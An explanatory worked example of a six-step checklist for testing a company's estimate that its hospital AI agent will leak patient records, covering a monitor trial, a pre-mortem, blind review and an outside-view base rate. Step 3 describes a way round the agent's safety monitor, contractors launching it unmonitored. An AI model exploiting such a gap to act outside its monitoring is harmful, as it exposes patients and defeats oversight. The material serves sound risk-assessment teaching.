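1. State the claim in numbers. Cedar defines an accident as a leak of at least 1,000 patients' records within a year at one hospital. It puts the chance at 2% for its own agent and 12% for Dogwood's, and says that anything above 5% is unacceptable. This changes no estimate, but it makes the claim possible to test. Cedar could game this step by defining the accident so that only Dogwood's known weaknesses count.

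2. Test the safeguard. Cedar's 2% assumes that the risk would be 20% without its monitor and that the monitor prevents 90% of leaks. In a randomised trial with fake records, it prevents 75%, which makes ΔP -15 percentage points instead of -18. Cedar's estimate rises to 5%. It could game the trial by including only leaks that are easy to catch.

3. Imagine the failure. Cedar's engineers separately write down how a leak might have happened. One realises that outside contractors can start the agent without the monitor. The team puts the chance of a leak by this route at 3%, which raises Cedar's total to about 8%. Cedar could game this step by listing only problems it has already solved, or by counting a planned repair as finished.

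4. Swap the names. Reviewers who built neither agent read both companies' evidence with the names removed. They find that Cedar gave itself credit for training hospital staff but gave Dogwood none for similar training. Correcting this lowers Dogwood's estimate from 12% to 10%. Cedar could game the comparison by leaving in details that identify its own agent.

5. Take the outside view. Of 100 similar agents used in hospitals for a year, 10 had such a leak. Giving this record and the companies' current estimates equal weight produces 9% for Cedar and leaves Dogwood at 10%. Cedar could game this step by looking at several records and choosing the most flattering.

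6. Let an outsider decide. An assessor whom both companies accept applies the 5% limit that Cedar set at the start. Cedar's agent would have passed at 2%, but at 9% it fails, and so does Dogwood's. Cedar could game the decision by withholding bad test results or by raising the limit after seeing the estimate.

The checklist reduced the gap from 10 percentage points to 1, mainly by raising Cedar's estimate of its own risk, but it can also overcorrect. If the monitor had prevented 90% of leaks and the engineers had found no way round it, Cedar's estimate would still have been 2% before the outside view. Averaging that with the record's 10% would have given 6%, and the agent would have failed. If most of the agents in the record had no monitor, Cedar could fairly object to including them, but Dogwood would have a reason to insist on it.
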